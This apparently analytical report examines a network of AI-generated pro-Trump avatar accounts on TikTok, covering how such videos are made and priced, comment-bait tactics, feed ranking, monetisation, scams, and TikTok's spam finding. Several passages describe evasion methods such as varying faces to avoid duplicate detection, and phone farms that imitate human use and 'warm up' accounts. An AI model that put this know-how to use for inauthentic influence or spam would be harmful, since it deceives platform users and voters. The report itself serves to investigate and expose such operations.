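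Advertisers also make small changes to test which version of an advertisement gets the best response, then make more of that version. Doublespeed, the company whose co-founder estimated the cost of the avatar posts for the Times, sells this as a service. Maiberg (2025), in *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media*, quotes its website: "Winners get cloned, not repeated." On the site, the company offers "1 video, 100 ways", with different openings, formats and lengths, and says the best performers become training data for later posts.

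The same sales pitch promises that each version will be "unique enough to avoid suppression". Platforms look for repeated material, and software that searches for copies of a known clip has less to match when a new face changes much of the picture. An operator might change the avatar just to post the same material again.

That explanation doesn't fit the "made a friend" videos well, though. Someone worried about detection would surely have changed the caption first, since rewording it is easy and a computer can quickly find every instance of "America,and". They would surely have reworded the biography shared by 13 accounts too. Either these operators didn't expect TikTok to look for repeated text or they didn't care much about losing accounts.

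The changes may also have been accidental. An image generator doesn't reliably produce the same face twice unless the user gives it a picture to copy. If someone typed a new request for a pretty Trump supporter every few days, the account would show a series of different women.

The best guess is perhaps that the operator of the account with 37 videos was testing faces, because its brunette became a blue-eyed blonde, closer to the look of the most successful avatars, including Jessica Foster and the one Trump reposted. View counts for each video would help check this, since an operator who was testing faces should have kept the popular ones and dropped the rest. If the aim was instead to reach separate audiences, the brunette and the blonde should have attracted noticeably different viewers. Hsu published neither the view counts nor the audience data, both of which TikTok would have had.

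### How an operator makes a video

TikTok sells advertisers a tool for making avatar videos, and its guide, *How to create Avatar videos with Symphony Creative Studio* (2025), explains the process. The user first picks a face from a library, then types a script and chooses a voice. The software generates the speech and captions, and the user can add music, stickers and text. When the user exports the video, the software moves the avatar's lips to match the words.

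The tool can also translate the script, so the user doesn't need to speak the audience's language. It adds an AI label to every video it exports. The accounts in the Times investigation had no such labels, so their operators probably used another tool or removed the label.

Some newer generators do most of this in one step. Google's Veo, for example, can produce video with matching speech from a written description. Tuquero found Veo's watermark on some of the videos of crying soldiers and noted that Veo's clips typically last no more than eight seconds. The line "If you support Trump, you just made a friend" takes about three seconds to say, so it fits in a single clip.

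Most of the work goes into the first video, which leaves the operator with a scene description, a script and a caption to reuse. To turn the blonde at the racetrack into the redhead at the basketball court, the operator may only need to change a few words in the description, generate another clip and paste in the old caption. A company that hired real women would have to find and pay each one and get her to the venue. The second generated video uses about as much computing as the first but takes the operator far less time.

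### The cost of a post, and Doublespeed's business

Zuhair Lakhani, who sells synthetic influencers, estimated a cost of $1 to $3 per post. Google's published prices for developers allow a rough check. Veo 3.1 with sound costs $0.05 to $0.40 per second at ordinary resolutions, depending on the version, so an eight-second clip costs $0.40 to $3.20. A still starting image adds about $0.13.

Operators also pay for clips they throw away, so three attempts at an eight-second clip with the middle version of Veo, at $0.10 per second, would cost $2.40. Longer videos would cost more, while free generators that run on a home graphics card would cost little beyond electricity. Lakhani's range looks about right for short clips.

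In September 2025, Google cut the price of the standard version of Veo 3 with sound from $0.75 to $0.40 per second, according to The Decoder. That lowered the cost of an eight-second clip from $6 to $3.20.

Doublespeed's prices are close to the top of the range. Maiberg reported in October 2025 that customers paid between $1,500 and $7,500 a month, and that the most expensive plan allowed 3,000 posts, or $2.50 per post. But the fee also covers getting the posts onto TikTok, the more unusual part of the business.

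The company does this with a phone farm, which consists of many real smartphones controlled remotely by software. The company says on its website that the system imitates natural phone use so that the platforms' algorithms classify the posts as human. Staff "warm up" the accounts by using them briefly before the advertising starts, so that they don't look brand new. AI does about 95% of the work on the content, and people add the finishing touches. Lakhani said on a podcast that one client had received 4.7 million views in under four weeks from 15 accounts, a figure that comes only from the company.

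a16z's *Doublespeed*, a profile on the website of its investor, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, lists four employees and a founding date of 2025. It is also the source of a boast that Hsu quoted, that one person can now do the work of a 30-person team costing $40,000 "at 10% of the cost". Lakhani wrote on X that the company first built the phone farm to replace human creators with AI, mainly for marketing, according to Futurism's *Spam as Service*.

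A hacker provided better evidence of Doublespeed's size. 404 Media reported that he had used a security hole to take control of more than 1,000 of the company's phones. He said he had told the company about the hole on October 31, 2025, and he still had access when the site wrote its report. He put the number of phones at around 1,100 and could see which TikTok accounts were assigned to them, according to Ynet's *Public opinion for sale*. Doublespeed was running at least hundreds of AI-generated accounts, which often promoted products without disclosing that the posts were advertisements. 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* describes a later breach, in which a hacker tried to make the fake influencers post memes calling Andreessen Horowitz the "antichrist".

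No published evidence connects Doublespeed with the pro-Trump accounts. Lakhani told Hsu that the company turned down political campaigns, and Maiberg had quoted him saying much the same six months earlier. The hacks do show that a tiny company could run hundreds of invented people at once and find paying customers for them.

### What 304 accounts might have cost

Nobody has published the total number of videos on the 304 accounts, or what their operators spent. But the account that the Times followed from February gives a figure to experiment with. If every account had posted 37 videos, the total would be

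304 × 37 = 11,248 videos

At $1 to $3 each, the videos would have cost about $11,000 to $34,000. The real number of videos could be far lower or higher. Some accounts disappeared during the tracking, others may have started months earlier, and there is no reason to think an account with an unusually changeable avatar posted at a typical rate.

This sum also leaves out people's time, which could easily have been the larger expense. Sam told KQED that he spent 30 minutes to an hour a day creating content for his one invented nurse. At that rate, 304 accounts would need 152 to 304 hours of work a day, or 19 to 38 people on eight-hour shifts. Giving ten accounts the same line, without fixing the pauses, would require far fewer people.

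## How the accounts asked for comments and followers

The videos cost only a few dollars each, but an operator got nothing for the money unless people responded. Many of the avatars therefore used comment bait, asking viewers to comment or follow. Hsu wrote that some of the accounts seemed, at least for now, to be less about politics than about increasing their engagement.

### What the avatars asked for

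Some lines asked only for a comment. The three avatars that the Rickey Smiley Morning Show described complained that the left says Republicans aren't united, then said, "I bet I can get a Trump supporter from every state to comment." A viewer can answer with one word, such as "Ohio", without having an opinion on Iran or knowing who Bad Bunny is. The complaint about the left makes answering a small act of loyalty, because a missing state would seem to prove the left right, and viewers from states with fewer Trump supporters, such as Vermont, may feel particularly needed.

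The bet also takes a lot of comments to win. If Trump supporters on TikTok were spread evenly across the fifty states and commented at random, the average number of comments needed to hear from every state would be

50 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50) ≈ 225

The real number would be higher because Vermont has far fewer Trump supporters than Texas. Nobody has to keep count, so people can keep answering long after every state has appeared.

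Tynan Files' *Attack of the AI Bimbots*, a newsletter post from April 2026, describes an evening spent searching TikTok for similar accounts, which may or may not have been among the 304. The accounts had fewer than 20 clips each and seemed to have started around the same time. When an avatar asked viewers to name their state, hundreds did, and some men tried to flirt with her.

On ten accounts, women in military fatigues told offended viewers to keep scrolling, then urged everyone else to "hit — follow", as Hsu transcribed it. Viewers who kept watching had turned down an invitation to leave, which may have made them feel that they had already taken a side, and following took only one more tap. The operator lost little by sending the others away, since people who disliked a video of a patriotic soldier were unlikely to follow her anyway.

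Another caption read "follow me first if like my live". "Live" presumably refers to TikTok's livestreaming feature, but the caption's English is poor enough that it could be a misspelling of "life". "First" could mean before the stream begins, or imply that the account will follow back. Hsu did not report whether any of the accounts streamed.

The avatar in a red MAGA hat that AFP quoted asked Trump voters to identify themselves in the comments and promised that in return "you've got yourself a new follower from Texas", according to The Star. The fake women on X made the same offer in 2024 when they said they wanted to follow anyone who supported Trump. It appeals most to people with few followers, who may be pleased that an attractive stranger has noticed them. Following someone back takes the operator almost no effort, and a viewer who never gets the promised follow is unlikely to complain.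 AFP did not report whether this account followed the commenters back.

The line "If you support Trump, you just made a friend" contains no request, but its friendly greeting invites a reply. Thirteen accounts had the same biography, which openly asked Trump supporters to "let me know".

### How a comment can help a video spread

Comments are useful to an operator partly because TikTok uses them to decide what to show. In its explanation of the For You feed, TikTok says that the system makes a separate prediction for each thing a viewer might do with a video, such as finishing it, skipping it, liking it, commenting on it or following its author. It then combines the predictions into one score. TikTok does not publish the formula, but a simple version would be a weighted sum:

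score = a × P(finish) + b × P(comment) + c × P(follow) + …

Here P is the predicted probability of each action, and a, b and c are the weights that TikTok gives them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a viewer has a 40% chance of finishing either of two videos, and that the chance of a comment is 0.5% for the ordinary video and 3% for the one with comment bait. If a comment counts ten times as much as finishing, the scores are 0.45 and 0.70, so the bait helps a lot. If the two actions count equally, the scores are 0.405 and 0.43, and the bait hardly matters. Nobody can work out the value of a comment without knowing how much each action counts.

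Some evidence suggests that TikTok values comments. In 2021 an employee gave The New York Times an internal document, which the company confirmed was genuine. It described likes and comments as important causes of how long people spend in the app and how often they come back. But TikTok (2023) singles out finishing a longer video as a strong sign of interest. Many of the clips in the Tynan Files post lasted about three seconds, so finishing one is probably a much weaker sign. Their message was in on-screen text, which a slow reader might have had to watch twice to finish.

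A comment also affects what the commenter sees next, so writing "Ohio" under one avatar's video may bring up other avatars that ask similar questions. Tynan Files complained that the avatars had flooded its writer's feed after one evening of searching.

TikTok tries to limit this repetition by replacing one of two consecutive videos if they are too similar, for example because they use the same sound. That might stop one viewer from seeing all ten women in fatigues in a row, but the videos could still reach ten different viewers.

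In its California filing, TikTok also says that posts with "like-for-like" promises or false incentives for following are not eligible for the For You feed. The offer of a new follower from Texas seems to fall under this rule, especially because that follower doesn't exist. The bet about the fifty states is harder to classify, because it offers viewers nothing. Meta bans encouraging likes, shares or follows under false pretences on Facebook and Instagram, which would cover much of what the AI-generated soldiers say.

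TikTok does not remove a post just for breaking its rule on bait. The post stays on the account's page and can still appear in search. Some of the avatars' posts had more than half a million views, so TikTok evidently did not keep all of them out of the feed, but Hsu did not say whether the most popular ones contained bait.

The outside evidence on ranking is also getting old. TikTok's public explanations date from 2023 and 2024, and a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over the American service on January 22, 2026. Cleva's *What does the new TikTok update mean for you*, a guide for creators on a company blog, says the algorithm is being retrained on American data. Nobody outside TikTok can say whether a one-word comment counts as much as a paragraph, or how many comments the system ignores as fake. The best test would be to compare an account's videos with and without bait, but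 the Times did not publish figures for individual videos.

### Fake comments

Hsu warned that bots might have inflated the engagement, and Tynan Files suspected that operators were using spare accounts to comment on their own videos. Such comments would help start a list of states, since a viewer is more likely to add "Ohio" below "Georgia" and "Idaho" than to an empty comment section.

Comments and likes are also easy to buy. The NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies online manipulation, tests platforms by paying for fake engagement. In one test of seven platforms, more than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 fake likes, comments, views and other interactions. The centre found that some platforms had become better at removing fakes, but engagement was still cheap to buy.

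Real people responded too. Researchers told Hsu that the comments suggested many users believed in the avatars. In an X post about Jessica Foster, Justine Moore, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that she was "genuinely floored" by how many men follow influencers who are clearly AI-generated. But comment and follower counts don't show how many of the accounts behind them belonged to real people, so any estimate of what an audience was worth starts with a number that may be too high.

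### Payments from TikTok

According to TikTok, an account's follower count and earlier successes do not directly affect whether the For You feed recommends its next video. A large following still brings more views, because followers see the account's posts, and it gives access to features that can earn money.

Livestreaming has the lowest threshold. DemandSage's *How Many Followers on TikTok to Go Live*, a 2026 guide based on TikTok's help page, lists a minimum of 1,000 followers and a minimum age of 18. The follower requirement varies by region, and some users report getting access with far fewer followers. Viewers can send virtual gifts during a stream, and the streamer can earn rewards from TikTok.

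This makes "follow me first if like my live" a plausible request from someone trying to reach 1,000 followers. But streaming as an avatar is harder than posting a short clip. The operator would need software that generates the woman in real time, or would have to play a recording, which couldn't answer viewers' questions. TikTok may also ask for an identity document, a credit card or a face scan to confirm the streamer's age, and under its rules, pretending to be someone else on a stream can lead to restrictions.

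The threshold for regular payments is higher. TikTok's *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program* (2024) requires at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the previous 30 days. Creators must also be adults in a country where the programme is available. Comments, likes and shares count towards the payment, along with originality, viewing time and how well the video matches popular searches. IBTimes UK's *TikTok Creators' Rewards Programme Faces Drastic Pay Reductions* gave the same thresholds in 2026.

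Several of the pro-Trump accounts had more than 35,000 followers, so they easily met the follower requirement. A single post with half a million views would have met the view requirement if those views came within 30 days. But the programme pays only for videos longer than one minute, and the friendship line takes only a few seconds to say. A one-minute video would cost roughly $3 to $24 at Google's prices, so even the cheapest would be at the top of Lakhani's estimate of $1 to $3 for these posts.

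AI-generated videos may not qualify for TikTok's rewards programme. Storrito, a company that sells a tool for scheduling Instagram posts, says in *How TikTok's AI Rules Affect Creator Rewards Program Eligibility* that TikTok excludes fully AI-generated videos. In its 2024 announcement, TikTok asked for original work but did not mention AI. An operator who left off the AI label might still have been paid until someone checked the videos.

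Creator payments therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the short clips. They could still explain some accounts, since nobody has published the lengths of all the videos. TikTok also doesn't let politicians and parties earn money from its creator programmes, which would have given an invented voter an advantage over a real politician.

### Hair removal cream, tours to China and $500 artwork

Some of the operators were selling things, which requires no minimum number of followers. Hsu found accounts that sold hair removal creams and others that sold tours to China. On Instagram, AFP found a pro-Trump avatar whose biography sent people to a website selling MAGA-themed artwork for up to $500.

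The account that the Times followed from February had 37 videos, which would cost between $37 and $111 at Lakhani's prices. Selling one $500 artwork could pay for them all several times over, even after printing and postage. AFP did not report whether anyone had bought one.

Other sellers were already using invented people in this way. Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, described a TikTok account named "Holistic Health Finds" that sold batana oil to promote hair growth, although no research supports that claim. The woman in its videos claimed at different times to be a doctor, to have modelled for Victoria's Secret and to be married to the best-paid plastic surgeon in Korea. Other creators and brands had used the same image of her. A Trump-supporting farm girl selling hair removal cream would be a similar sales method, but would appeal to patriotism rather than claim medical training.

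The tours to China are a stranger match for an audience that likes "America First". The operator may have had a connection to a Chinese travel business, or a travel business may only have been willing to pay. The advertisements provide very little evidence about whether a government was involved.

The accounts' posts about entertainment, sports and religion could help a seller attract more people or find out which subjects got the best response. But the political bots on X in 2024 also posted about sports, so such posts would be just as useful to a propagandist.

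Operators can also make money by advertising other businesses. Indicator found 23 Instagram accounts of attractive AI-generated women that appeared to be promoting a gambling website. Together they had more than two million followers. According to Indicator, operators more commonly send men to a site where they can buy nude images, much as Jessica Foster's operator sent them to paid pages.

### Selling the account, or finding people to scam

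An operator can also sell the account itself. The buyer gets an existing audience and can then change the name, face and subject. The account whose avatar changed six times shows how easily a new owner could do this. TikTok bans buying and selling followers, and Meta bans selling accounts, which suggests that people try. But there is no published evidence that anyone sold one of the 304 accounts.

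Hsu wrote that several of the accounts looked like romance scams, also known as catfishing, in which someone uses a false identity to begin an online relationship and usually asks for money later. Comment bait would make victims much easier to find, because a man who tells an AI-generated woman that he is a Trump supporter from Ohio probably believes she is real and has given the scammer two subjects for a first private message. Hsu did not describe any such messages or identify anyone who had lost money.

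Researchers have documented the later stages of this kind of fraud elsewhere. In March 2026, le Roux reported in *Fauxmantic Overtures*, published by Graphika, that synthetic dating profiles on social platforms were leading people into an online scam run by Chinese operators. Nothing published connects that scam with the pro-Trump avatars.

A better example of how a large TikTok following can help a fraudster comes from *TikTok Lawyers Face Their AI Clones* (Rabiyah, 2026), an investigation for Documented, a New York news site that covers immigrants. Somebody copied the account of Mohammad Saleem, an immigration lawyer, and used the copy to collect thousands of dollars in fake legal fees through payment apps. The fake account had more than 90,000 followers at its peak in May 2025, when Saleem had 160,000. That many followers must have made it look like a real law firm. Another fake account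 used an AI-generated video of Saleem to send people to a WhatsApp number that wasn't his.

Saleem began reporting the larger account to TikTok in August 2024, and it was still active in April 2026. A scammer with a popular account may therefore have plenty of time to use it.

### Whether the bait shows a motive

Daniel Schiff, GRAIL's other co-director, told AFP that many of the AI influencers had commercial goals, "using politics as a means rather than an end". TikTok also concluded that the 304 accounts were spam. Some accounts sold creams, tours or artwork, which is evidence that those accounts had commercial goals. Asking for comments is much weaker evidence of this, because propagandists also need followers.

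Spamouflage, the Chinese operation behind the Harlan persona, also wanted American audiences. Fortune (2024) reported that some of its fake accounts seemed designed to appeal to Republicans and others to Democrats. The accounts mostly recycled posts from real users on the far right and far left. An operator trying to influence voters through such accounts would have good reason to ask those voters to comment and follow.

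Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose that 90% of operators who want money use comment bait, and 80% of propagandists do. Someone who began by thinking the two motives equally likely should then put the chance of a money motive at

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 53%

That barely changes the chance. Now suppose that 30% of operators who want money link to a shop, but only 3% of propagandists do. Finding a shop link would raise the chance that an operator wants money from 50% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.03), or about 91%. Finding no link would lower it only to about 42%, because most operators who want money in this example don't link to a shop either.

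The motives can also be mixed. A content farm might take a political client's money and sell hair removal cream from the same accounts. Hsu thought many of the accounts seemed intent on changing people's political opinions, unlike the ones that mainly collected followers. But an operator who has learned that attacks on the "radical left" attract viewers might post the same videos without caring who wins the midterms.

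How the operators used the replies would be more informative. A scammer would send private messages to the lonely men, while a campaign would presumably care more about commenters in states with close elections. The bet about every state includes safe states like Wyoming as well as close ones like Michigan. That fits someone who just wants comments slightly better, but a campaign could sort the answers afterwards.

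The account that the Times followed from its first post in early February was only about ten weeks old when Hsu's article appeared. If an account that young had nothing to sell, its operator might have been interested only in politics, or might still have been gathering potential customers.

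## April 2026: TikTok's finding and the question of who ran the accounts

Hsu's article did not name anyone behind the 304 accounts. The experts she consulted thought the accounts might come from a hired content farm, a foreign influence operation, an experiment or something else, but said it was difficult to tell. A month later, AFP still didn't know who ran the avatars, according to The Star. No report since then appears to have named an operator, although investigators have learned more about the people behind some similar accounts.

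TikTok told Hsu that it had carefully reviewed the 304 accounts and found "zero indication of covert influence operations". It concluded that the operators were spammers trying to gain engagement, which it called "an unfortunate regular occurrence across phones and social media", and said it was removing the accounts.

TikTok's finding rules out less than it seems to, because the company did not tell Hsu who the spammers were, where they lived or whether anyone had paid them.

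### What TikTok counts as covert influence and as spam

The rules that applied in April were in force from September 13, 2025, until September 24, 2026, according to TikTok's *Community Guidelines* (2026). In the copy attached to its California filing, TikTok defines a covert influence operation as a network of accounts that work together to mislead people or TikTok's systems and "try to strategically influence public discussion".

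Pegum (2024), in *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour*, explained how the company applies this definition. Pegum was TikTok's global head of product for authenticity and transparency. Investigators look for evidence of three things:

- coordination, such as accounts that share an operator or devices, or that work together to spread a narrative
- deception, such as a hidden location or a fake persona
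- an attempt to manipulate public debate in order to affect a community's decisions, beliefs or opinions

A foreign government doesn't have to be involved. TikTok's examples of banned activity include accounts that secretly coordinate to promote a candidate or political issue. In April 2025, weeks before the Philippine midterm elections, TikTok took down three networks that operated inside the country and favoured some politicians over others. One had only 124 accounts, according to South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down covert influence networks targeting Philippines midterm elections*.

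TikTok gives examples of spam instead of defining it: using automation to run many accounts or send repetitive content, posting a lot of irrelevant material, and buying or selling followers or engagement for financial gain. Someone who automatically posts the same video from ten accounts is spamming, whether the video promotes Trump or a hair removal cream.

Many of the 304 accounts seem to pass Pegum's first two tests on public evidence alone. Clusters of them shared scripts and characters, and an AI-generated woman who claims to live in Texas is plainly a fake persona. TikTok's verdict therefore depended mostly on the operators' aims. Pegum wrote that people seeking money often use elections to attract engagement, and that TikTok does not class them as running covert influence operations unless they meet the criteria.

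That makes "zero indication" an odd choice of words. Hundreds of videos in which invented voters praise a president and attack the "radical left" in an election year are surely some indication of an attempt to influence opinion, even if the real aim was to sell something. TikTok presumably meant the narrower claim that it had found nothing suspicious beyond the videos themselves, and it may well be right about that.

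### What TikTok could see that outsiders could not

The Times and the researchers could study videos, captions, comments and follower counts. TikTok could also check which devices the operators had used, where and when they had logged in, and what contact details they had given. If an account had earned money through TikTok, the company would have a record of where it sent the payment.

Such records could show whether the accounts had one operator or several, which can't be determined from the videos. If the accounts with the farm girl and the accounts with the woman in the wheelchair all used the same few phones, they probably had one operator. Separate phones, payment details and working hours for each cluster would suggest several.

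TikTok has experience detecting covert influence operations. Pegum reported that from the start of 2024 to early December, the company disrupted more than 40 new covert influence networks and removed more than 70,000 accounts under its covert influence policies, including tens of thousands that belonged to people trying to return. In one German case, it removed 42 accounts whose operators had coordinated on a messaging service outside TikTok. Its opinion about the 304 accounts therefore deserves some weight, and is probably the best evidence against a large, centrally run state operation.

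But the statement that Hsu reported included none of the underlying evidence, so outsiders can only decide how far to trust TikTok. It did not name any countries, give the number of operators or identify any shared devices. It also applied a single conclusion to all 304 accounts, although Hsu had described several clusters and some accounts with no reported links.

TikTok's internal data has limits too. A phone farm like Doublespeed's can run each account on its own real phone, which removes the most obvious technical link between the accounts. A client can also email its scripts to a content farm and pay by bank transfer, in which case TikTok would see the farm's phones but no trace of the client.

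Pegum offered another reason to think that the accounts were spam. Fake behaviour that outsiders can see is usually not part of a covert network, she wrote, because the people who run such networks work much harder to hide the links. By that reasoning, the use of the same ungrammatical biography in 13 profiles suggests that the accounts were not part of a covert network.

This is a sensible rule of thumb, but political operators can be careless. The person behind the 2024 bots on X let them post that they were language models, and one Spamouflage profile openly mentioned its "broken English".

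Spam is also far more common. TikTok removed 86,288,705 fake accounts worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, according to B360 Nepal's *TikTok Releases Q1 2026 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. At the 2024 rate, it would remove about 19,000 accounts for covert influence in a quarter, or one for every 4,500 fake accounts. A randomly chosen fake account is therefore very unlikely to belong to a known influence operation. But the Times looked for accounts that promoted a president's movement, and propagandists must be much more common among those than among fake accounts in general.

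### Whether TikTok finished the removals

TikTok does not appear to have confirmed that it finished removing the accounts.

TikTok's enforcement reports are little help. The report for the first quarter of 2026 ends in March, before the company announced its finding. A report for the right months would still not list the 304 accounts, because TikTok publishes only totals for spam. In the first quarter, it removed about 284,000 times that many fake accounts.

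TikTok publishes much more detail about covert influence operations than about spam. For the third quarter of 2022, its *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* listed each network separately, with the source of the detection, the number of accounts and the number of followers. TikTok (2025) mentions monthly disclosures about such operations. TikTok called all the clusters of avatars spam. If it had classed even one as covert influence, the public would probably have learned how big it was and where TikTok thought it came from.

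### Who ran TikTok in the United States

TikTok USDS Joint Venture had been running the American service since January. American investors own most of it, and its founding statement, published by the investment firm Silver Lake, gives it responsibility for content moderation and transparency reports.

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company before the change, still licenses its algorithm to the venture. In a letter dated May 29, Senator Edward Markey (2026) asked the venture's president whether the licence also covered content moderation and which functions ByteDance still controlled. He complained that the venture had disclosed little about its safeguards and requested answers by June 18. In February, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) had argued in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users* that the venture needed to be more open for its protections against Chinese influence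 to work.

Hsu attributed the finding only to "TikTok", so it isn't clear whether the new company's staff did the whole review or used ByteDance's systems and investigators. The venture had just promised to protect Americans from foreign manipulation, so it had an obvious interest in calling the accounts spam. It also had a strong reason to look carefully, because missing a foreign operation would have been much more embarrassing than finding one.

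### How YouTube and Meta responded

YouTube told Hsu that it was reviewing channels with political AI avatars and terminating those that broke its rules on spam and deceptive practices. She did not report how many channels it terminated. Later statistics are unlikely to show this, because YouTube counts terminations for deceptive practices together with those for spam and scams, as Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* explains.

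Google, which owns YouTube, publishes a separate list of influence campaigns. The April entries in its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) include no campaign supporting an American party. In May, Google terminated 157 YouTube channels in an investigation into influence operations linked to the United States. The channels supported one American party and criticised another, but Google did not name the parties or the operator, or mention AI avatars.

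Those channels could include the nine that Alethea found, and the timing would fit a review that began in April. Nothing else connects the two sets, and the party could just as easily be the Democrats. The entry mainly shows that Google was willing that spring to call a partisan network with American links an influence operation.

Meta's reply dealt only with AI labels, not with who ran the accounts GRAIL had found on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy bans coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal. In the reply Hsu reported, the company did not say whether it had checked the accounts against that policy or removed any of them.

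### Three ways for accounts to share a video

The repeated scripts, faces and biographies could have come from one operator, from a common supplier or from strangers copying a successful video.

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar et al., 2026) tested ways of detecting coordination in TikTok videos about the 2024 presidential election. It found coordinated accounts that used AI-generated voiceovers and replicated content partly through automation. Using TikTok's features for replying to a video or combining it with one's own was poor evidence of coordination, because ordinary people use them all the time.

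By these standards, the ten women who spoke the same line with the same strange pauses are good evidence of coordination. Someone who reposts a clip normally keeps the face, so a copier would have had to pair the old sound or script with a new woman. That is possible but takes more effort, so a single operator or a common supplier seems more likely than copying.

We can't infer much about politics from either possibility. Businesses also use AI-generated women on TikTok. *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes sobbing ones promoting weight-loss drug trackers, AI companions and wellness services. Someone who makes videos for an app could use the same software to make videos for Trump supporters.

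### Independent spammers

TikTok's explanation is most plausible for the accounts that sold something. Hair removal cream, tours to China and a possible romance scam have so little in common that they suggest several people with different plans. A single operator could advertise several products, but would probably not run both a travel business and a romance scam.

The posts about sports, entertainment and religion fit this explanation, since a seller has no reason to stick to politics. The poor English fits too. Few native speakers would write that they were "sharing you the truth", although "Of you support Trump" could be anyone's typo, because O and I are next to each other on the keyboard. Sam, the medical student behind the fake nurse, shows that one person in India could create a popular fake Trump supporter without the help of a government or a campaign.

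Operators who only wanted money could still have all chosen the same politics. Some of them might have been expected to try inventing Democrats, but sellers tend to copy whatever already works, and Jessica Foster had shown how well a blonde Trump supporter could work.

Accounts that posted political videos and sold nothing are harder to explain, since most of their clips seem too short to qualify for TikTok's creator payments. Their operators may have been building audiences to use or sell later, but the same explanation could be given for any account whose purpose is unknown.

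### A hired content farm

A content farm would explain the repetition more easily than a crowd of independent spammers would. Workers who have to fill dozens of accounts save time by reusing a script, and they may not care that a comma is missing. If the farm is abroad, its workers may write awkward English. The sports videos could keep the accounts active between orders, and selling the cream could bring in extra income.

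A content farm could explain almost any mix of posts, because it would sell products if a shop hired it, praise Trump if a political group did, and do both if it had two customers. The public evidence therefore doesn't count strongly against a farm or show who its customers would have been.

Lakhani told Hsu that Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties had all tried to hire Doublespeed. He said the company refused because of "a moral compass thing", but that "there are a lot of companies out there that are taking those contracts". He said the contracts were "very tempting" and bigger than his usual work.

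Lakhani is describing his competitors, so he has an interest in making his own company look principled. He named no other firm in the article and did not claim to know who ran the pro-Trump accounts. His remark is decent evidence that political customers were looking for this service in early 2026, but not that one of them bought these videos.

*Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) later described a business that used real actors to produce nearly identical videos attacking Democrats. Dozens of similar political videos can evidently appear because a company found them profitable to make.

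### A foreign influence operation

The awkward English, the tours to China and the platinum blonde avatar's first accent might all suggest a foreign operator, but a foreign operator isn't necessarily running a foreign influence operation. A student in Hanoi who sells cream to Trump supporters works for himself, and a content farm in Manila might work for an American customer.

A more useful test is whether the videos served a foreign government's interests. Spamouflage was exposed partly because it attacked a Chinese virologist who would have meant little to most American voters. Nobody has reported anything comparable from the 304 accounts. Their videos covered American concerns such as abortion, Bad Bunny and Gavin Newsom. They also covered the war in Iran, which matters to foreign governments, but Hsu did not report what the avatars said about it, and it would be odd for Iran to flatter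 the American military.

The accounts' pro-Trump politics don't rule out the possibility that a government ran them. In October 2026, Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* quoted a Bloomberg report that Russian operators were using AI-generated clips of celebrities to attack Democrats on X. An operation of that kind could post only about American subjects and still serve Russian interests.

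TikTok, however, found no sign of covert influence after a review with far better data than anyone else had. The accounts that sold cream are also less likely to have been part of a state operation, though an operator might use a shop as cover. A foreign government may have run a few of the accounts, but the public evidence gives no particular reason to think so.

A network's location can be easier to establish than its sponsor. In *Stolen Faces*, Steel (2026) judged that a different network of 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts was almost certainly run from outside North America.

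### An experiment

Hsu did not explain what kind of experiment the experts had in mind. Academic researchers might want to know whether people believe AI avatars, and a marketing company might want to test a new product before selling it. The account that changed its avatar six times would fit either kind of experiment, as would using one script with several faces.

University researchers are unlikely to have run all the accounts. Researchers who deceive people usually need an ethics board's approval, and it's hard to imagine a board approving apparent romance scams or sales of cream. Researchers would also have had reason to come forward once TikTok began removing their accounts.

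A company would have fewer such obligations. It could have tested a video generator on a popular political subject, then left the accounts online. That might explain a small cluster with no products and few posts. But advertisers also routinely test different faces, so the changes alone can't distinguish an experiment from a business.

### A domestic campaign

Zach Parkinson, communications director of the Republican National Committee (RNC), told Hsu that the committee was not involved in the accounts. He said Republican campaigns should use every tool they could, including AI, but that AI was "not a silver bullet" and that "authenticity is still king".

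There's no evidence that the denial is false, but Parkinson spoke only for the RNC. Candidates, state parties, outside political groups, donors and volunteers can all act without the committee, and a consultant might hire a content farm without telling the client exactly what it would post. Trump's repost of the platinum blonde avatar shows only that he, or someone with access to his account, had come across the video, as an ordinary user could have.

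The videos look unlike most campaign work. The 2024 bots on X had targeted particular state contests, but Hsu reported no such targets for the TikTok accounts. The avatars praised Trump, who was not on the ballot in 2026, and she did not describe them endorsing candidates for Congress or telling viewers how to register to vote.

Spam is a better explanation than a campaign for most of the accounts that Hsu described, because a campaign would have had to accept the misspelling "presidont" and tours to China. A campaign might still have been gathering followers in spring and planning to mention candidates in autumn. TikTok's removals, if it completed them, would have ended that plan before anyone could see it.

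### How a spammer could have a political client

Daniel Schiff and Andrew Yoon explained the avatars differently. Schiff believed that many were made for profit, and he told AFP that he expected "financial profit" to be the main reason for creating synthetic influencers as the election approached. Yoon told Hsu that the operators were "trying to spread political messages and give an illusion of a consensus". He thought the sheer number of videos seemed designed to create that illusion.

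They may have been describing different accounts, since Hsu saw signs of both motives. Yoon's argument from numbers is not very strong by itself, because spammers also post as many videos as possible, hoping one will succeed.

Both could also be right about the same account. Suppose a content farm runs 50 pro-Trump accounts and normally earns its money from hair removal cream. A political consultant pays the farm to post 1,000 videos about the "radical left", and afterwards it goes back to selling cream. The order would cost $2,500 at $2.50 per post, which is what Doublespeed's largest plan works out to.

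The consultant wants votes, while the farm's owner wants money and may not care who wins the election. If TikTok reviewed the accounts, it would find automation, repeated scripts and a shop, and could honestly call them spam without discovering the consultant. But under TikTok's definition, the accounts would still count as a secret, coordinated effort to influence politics, whatever the owner's motives.

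Such a deal would also break TikTok's ban on all paid political advertising, which includes paying creators for political posts, whether or not they disclose it. Hsu did not report whether TikTok had looked for such payments.

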